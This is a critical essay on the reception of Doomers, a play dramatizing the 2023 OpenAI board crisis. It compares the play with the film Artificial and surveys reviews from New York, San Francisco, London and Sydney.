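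Without these events, an audience may suppose that Seth will win because he is domineering and the directors are hopeless. Altman's personality surely helped him, but it also helped that OpenAI's employees had somewhere else to go. The play also ends too early to show what the safety camp lost through its defeat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. The company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team.

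### Gasda's case for inventing people

Gasda told TechCrunch that he was using the night of the firing as a small setting for larger questions about AI, and he never promised an accurate history. He found the real directors hard to read, and he told Kulp that he wanted a wider range of people in the boardroom because the play was a comedy.

This is a fair defence of including Eli and Richard, who bring in opinions that four cautious directors might not have produced. It explains less well why the play leaves out the quarrel about honesty. The directors had raised candour in their first public statement, and Toner and McCauley had given their account in The Economist before the play opened. However, the most revealing evidence came later, in Sutskever's deposition and at the trial.

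### Guadagnino's film

The Italian director Luca Guadagnino has made a much bigger production of the same story. His film *Artificial* is a drama about Altman and the 2023 crisis (mxdwn Movies, *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Becomes a Hollywood Story Of Its Own*, 2026). The distributor Neon bought the worldwide rights from Amazon MGM (Film News, *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI and Sam Altman movie Artificial finds a new home*). The film premiered at the New York Film Festival in autumn 2026, and Cheshire called it "Brilliant. And scary." (*NYFF 2026*, 2026). It opens in American cinemas on Christmas Day (Heath, *New 'Artificial' trailer*, 2026).

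Guadagnino uses Altman's real name and covers OpenAI's origins, while Gasda covers a single night. Guadagnino also seems readier to pass judgment. Andrew Garfield plays Altman as "a manipulative Bond villain", according to The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026). Gasda's Seth is vain and childish, but the play never makes clear whether he deceived anyone.

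## How did critics and people working in AI receive the play?

Critics disagreed about nearly everything in *Doomers*, but most who compared its two acts preferred the first. San Francisco reviewers liked the play most, while the New York Times and most London critics had serious complaints. People who work in AI took an interest in it, and a few helped Gasda make it, but hardly any seem to have published an opinion of it.

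| Reviewer | Production | Overall view |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times critic | New York | unfavourable |
| Venis, Air Mail | New York | favourable |
| Kruger, TheatreStorm | San Francisco | very favourable |
| Waldron, Theatrius | San Francisco | favourable, with doubts about Act Two |
| Local News Matters | San Francisco | favourable |
| PULP | Sydney | favourable |
| BroadwayWorld's London critic | London | mixed |
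| London Box Office | London | mostly unfavourable |
| Youngish Perspective | London | mixed (3.5 out of 5) |
| Monaghan, New Statesman | London | interested in it mainly as a document |

### Lively talk or old arguments?

The New York Times critic saw Gasda's own production at the Manhattan gallery in February 2025. The critic wrote that the characters' ethical arguments would feel "rehashed" to anyone who had followed AI at all. The critic also didn't believe these people would say such things to one another on such a night, and called the monologues "flagrantly unlikely".

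A month later in San Francisco, Waldron wrote in Theatrius of being "so exhilarated listening to dialogue" for the first time in longer than memory served. Kruger, reviewing the same production for TheatreStorm, called the dialogue "real conversation, without a hint of artifice". (Kruger wrote the review with some help from ChatGPT, one of the play's credited dramaturgs, which is a novel conflict of interest.)

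Kruger and the Times critic disagree about whether the dialogue is believable, but they were judging different things. Kruger admired how the characters speak. The actors overlapped on almost every line, sometimes for whole paragraphs, so that watching them felt like eavesdropping. The Times critic objected to what the characters say, and a conversation can sound natural even if nobody would have it in the hours after a chief executive lost his job.

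Tech Brew's reporter wrote in *OpenAI drama gets a theater treatment* (2025) that watching the New York production sometimes felt like being a fly on the wall in a start-up's war room, until a joke about polycules or a weighty monologue brought back the satire.

Gasda's research gives some support to each side. He took the doom scenarios from people in the industry, so people in AI do talk like this. But the people he heard were relaxing after a play, with three hours to spare. Executives in a crisis have lawyers and staff to deal with, and the messages between Altman and Murati that came out in court were short and practical. The Times critic therefore has the better case on plausibility. The objection isn't fatal, since Hamlet also philosophizes in the middle of a crisis, but Gasda's naturalistic style makes the speeches harder to excuse.

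### What do the characters stand to lose?

BroadwayWorld's critic, who saw the London production in September 2025, found "many pearls of wisdom" in the script but thought the play failed. The critic called the characters "vessels for the AI debate" and could not tell what any of them would lose if either side won. The critic also found the personal motives in the script stereotypical, citing a woman who takes on a leadership role to make up for not being a mother.

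Waldron had thought the opposite in San Francisco: "Characters know what they are fighting for and the stakes could not be higher."

Waldron meant the stakes for humanity, and none are higher than extinction. But extinction is hard to build a scene around, because everyone on stage would lose the same thing and nobody in either room can hasten or prevent it that night. BroadwayWorld's critic wanted smaller stakes for an individual character. The play's publicity encouraged that expectation by billing it as "Glengarry Glen Ross for the AI age". In David Mamet's play about property salesmen, the audience knows that the men who sell least will lose their jobs.

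Seth has something at stake because he wants his company back. Waldron described Act One as a fight over who sits on the throne. The directors have less at stake. They fear Seth's revenge, but Mei is already rich and Richard thinks the technology is worthless. The Times critic complained of "a striking lack of tension" for a play about such a fraught moment, and felt Gasda had taken the audience's interest for granted.

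### The trouble with Act Two

Five critics in four cities preferred Act One. The Times critic called it "by far the stronger half". The critic wrote that lines about overseeing risk and malfeasance were "deadly" without characters and situations to make an audience care.

BroadwayWorld's London critic thought Gasda expressed his ideas sharply before the interval and then buried them in corporate jargon. The critic also found it odd to replace the whole cast halfway through, and thought the play missed an opportunity by having the directors discuss Seth's motives without ever meeting him. Waldron complained that the actors talked over one another too often and that it was harder to see what the second act was about. London Box Office's reviewer found the act "altogether less assured", with directors who seemed either greedy or out of their depth.

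In Sydney, PULP's reviewer also found the first half "markedly the stronger act", but praised two actors, Ben Blackler as the founder and Bryson Grenfell as a polyamorist in a midlife crisis.

Since these critics saw four separate productions, the weakness is probably in the script. Reviewers wrote most about Seth, and Gasda removes him at the interval. The audience then has to learn five new names and start the argument again.

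Youngish Perspective's London critic was the exception. After struggling to follow Act One, the critic found Act Two "slightly more legible", which made its characters easier to enjoy. In the critic's view, James Holmes played Richard with "a kind of campness only obscene wealth can buy", and Paddy Echlin gave an honest impression of Eli's unusual mind, but Mei was less successful, a caricature of her generation with a PinkPantheress song. Even so, the critic thought the play could feel like "one argument played twice".

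Richard was popular elsewhere too, probably partly because he is the only character who is bored by the subject. Local News Matters praised the comic timing of Evan Sokol, who played him in San Francisco, and BroadwayWorld's critic welcomed the humour in Richard's clashes with Mei.

PULP defended the play's repetition. In its reading, the people in both rooms have in effect already decided that nobody will regulate their product, and they talk so that they can tell themselves they talked about it. A plot that goes nowhere therefore portrays them accurately, and their circular talk becomes a "droning hum" through which the audience hears that they care only about themselves.

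This makes good sense of the characters, but it is a risky defence of the play because it could excuse almost any dull second act. An audience that has understood the point by the interval doesn't need another hour of it. PULP's writer also had ties to the production, having scanned tickets at the door and known the producer and the sound engineer, and cheerfully admitted this in the review.

### Who is the joke on?

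Youngish Perspective's critic went to the London production knowing little about AI and hoping to learn something. Partway through Act One, the critic looked around and realized that "this play was not made for people like me". The review argues that Gasda pointed at the absurdities of the very rich without criticizing them, and proved that he could "write elites to the elites".

The Times critic, who saw the play in New York, similarly suspected that it was trying "to mirror a culture and ingratiate itself with it". The critic's examples were the polycule jokes, of which one would have been enough, and a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, which got "a nasty laugh" when Seth used it and which another character repeats in Act Two. London Box Office's reviewer thought the London production often came close to being smug.

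Before the premiere, Gasda told AFP that he was "trying to speak to both audiences", insiders and people who never think about AI, and that he wanted the second group to start thinking about it. Youngish Perspective's critic was in the second group, so this review is the most direct evidence that Gasda didn't always succeed.

Venis, writing about the New York production in *Air Mail*, was more favorable about the satire. Venis saw Seth's circle as narcissists like those in *Dimes Square*, "only with money and power", and thought Gasda had made their drive understandable without making it less frightening.

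Venis doesn't answer the London complaint, which was about who is missing from the play. Everyone on stage is an executive, an investor, a board member or a highly paid expert. No character has lost a job to MindMesh's chatbot, and the people whose lives Alina says are at risk are discussed but never appear.

Gasda had made much the same protest himself. In The Spectator, he complained that the public had no say over AI and wrote that he felt a duty to explore the "comic blindness" of the elite deciding for everyone else. He told TechCrunch that artists might be "toothless financially and toothless technologically" but had as much right as anyone to portray the AI world. The Spectator essay is much angrier than the play that reviewers describe. Gasda keeps the audience shut in with the elite for two hours, which shows how little these people think about anyone outside but also leaves outsiders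 with no one to speak for them.

### A record of a strange moment

Monaghan, writing in the New Statesman after a London preview, valued *Doomers* as a document of the "weird culture" behind companies that affect everyone's lives. He thought this might interest British audiences more than American ones, and hardly discussed whether the play is good.

Monaghan also thought the play would be of historical interest because it shows what it was like to know that AI might soon change everything and to have no idea how to think about it. He recognized the standard arguments on stage, such as comparing AI to the discovery of fire or the industrial revolution, and the "cul-de-sacs" they lead to. The Times critic considered the familiarity of these arguments a fault, but Monaghan thought it made them worth preserving, because later audiences would want to know what people kept saying.

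Gasda had begun to see the play this way too, telling Waite in London that audiences were watching a play about "the recent but also very distant past". The line about MindMesh being unable to do high-school calculus had certainly aged. It was a reasonable thing to say about a chatbot in November 2023, but by September 2025 real chatbots could solve much harder problems.

Monaghan's argument doesn't rescue the play from the other complaints. Historians value plenty of documents that nobody would pay to sit through.

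### Why did the critics disagree?

The acting explains less of the critics' disagreement than one might expect, since Sam Hyrkin played Seth in New York, San Francisco and London. The Times critic saw a sociopath "who lacks the requisite charm", while Kruger saw the "charismatic center of the piece". The Times critic also called the New York cast "nicely polished" and blamed the writing.

Critics' knowledge of AI doesn't simply predict whether they admired the play. Waldron and Kruger both advised that it is easier to follow for people who know the subject, and Youngish Perspective's critic had trouble without that knowledge, although the London audience got a glossary. Knowing too little therefore does seem to make the play less enjoyable. The Times critic implied that knowing the subject also makes it less enjoyable, because the arguments are then stale. But Kruger, who knew the arguments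 well enough to open the review with an explanation of AGI and the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades, was thrilled by the play.

The play's reception varied by city. All three San Francisco reviewers liked it, and they had local reasons to feel close to it. Waldron praised costumes that captured the local tech dress codes, and noted that Altman had served on the new mayor's transition team. The tech culture seemed foreign to London Box Office's reviewer, who wondered about being "just a tad too British" for the play and recommended it to "nerds, geeks and aspiring megalomaniacs".

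But the productions also differed from city to city. In San Francisco, Ash Baker used a table, a few chairs and no theatrical lighting, so the audience had only the talk to attend to. The London production had a set by the designer Tom Dixon, which London Box Office's reviewer compared to a furniture showroom, and Zsuzsa Magyar kept the actors constantly moving. None of these critics compared two productions, and each of the main cities had only three or four reviews, so a favorable response attributed to local interest may instead be due to Baker's staging.

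### What did people in AI think?

Gasda told AFP that his plays often attract people from the tech industry and that he expected them to make up much of the audience. Some seem to have come. In Sydney, PULP's writer scanned the ticket of a man wearing clothing from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Kruger mentions in passing that *Doomers* had "attracted a lot of attention in the tech/AI community", but doesn't name anyone or say whether the attention was friendly.

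According to publicity for the London production in BroadwayWorld, the New York and San Francisco runs sold out. The play's later return to Manhattan is consistent with steady demand, but neither the reported sellouts nor the return shows who bought the tickets.

The talk after the San Francisco opening night was the best opportunity to hear from people working in AI. Gasda used it to compare his characters to Shakespeare's kings and queens. The Local News Matters report says the audience knew well how Altman had returned to OpenAI with Microsoft's help, but it doesn't record what anyone in the audience thought of the play or how many of them worked in AI.

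Some AI professionals supported *Doomers* by reading drafts aloud with Gasda, and Isobel McCrum, the Microsoft specialist, helped produce the London run. Her involvement is the clearest sign of approval from anyone in the field, but as a producer she was hardly neutral.

Gasda wanted the play to be realistic enough for insiders, but theatre critics can't determine whether it is. Kruger called Hyrkin "utterly convincing playing a genius", but was judging the acting and wasn't in OpenAI's boardroom. TechCrunch's reporter, who at least covers the industry, saw "meticulous research" in the play and thought it captured the nuances of Silicon Valley culture.

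Gasda told Tech Brew that he couldn't say whether any of the people he portrayed had seen the play. Altman received the script, but he doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly. Neither do Murati, the former directors or Yudkowsky, whom the play puts on the board although he never joined it. No first-hand review by an AI safety writer has surfaced, though there could easily be one in a newsletter or podcast.

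This silence has more likely explanations than contempt. *Doomers* played in small rooms for a few weeks at a time, and most people in AI never had a convenient chance to see it. Several of those closest to the real events also had good reason not to discuss them, because Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was under way during every production in 2025 and they could expect to testify.
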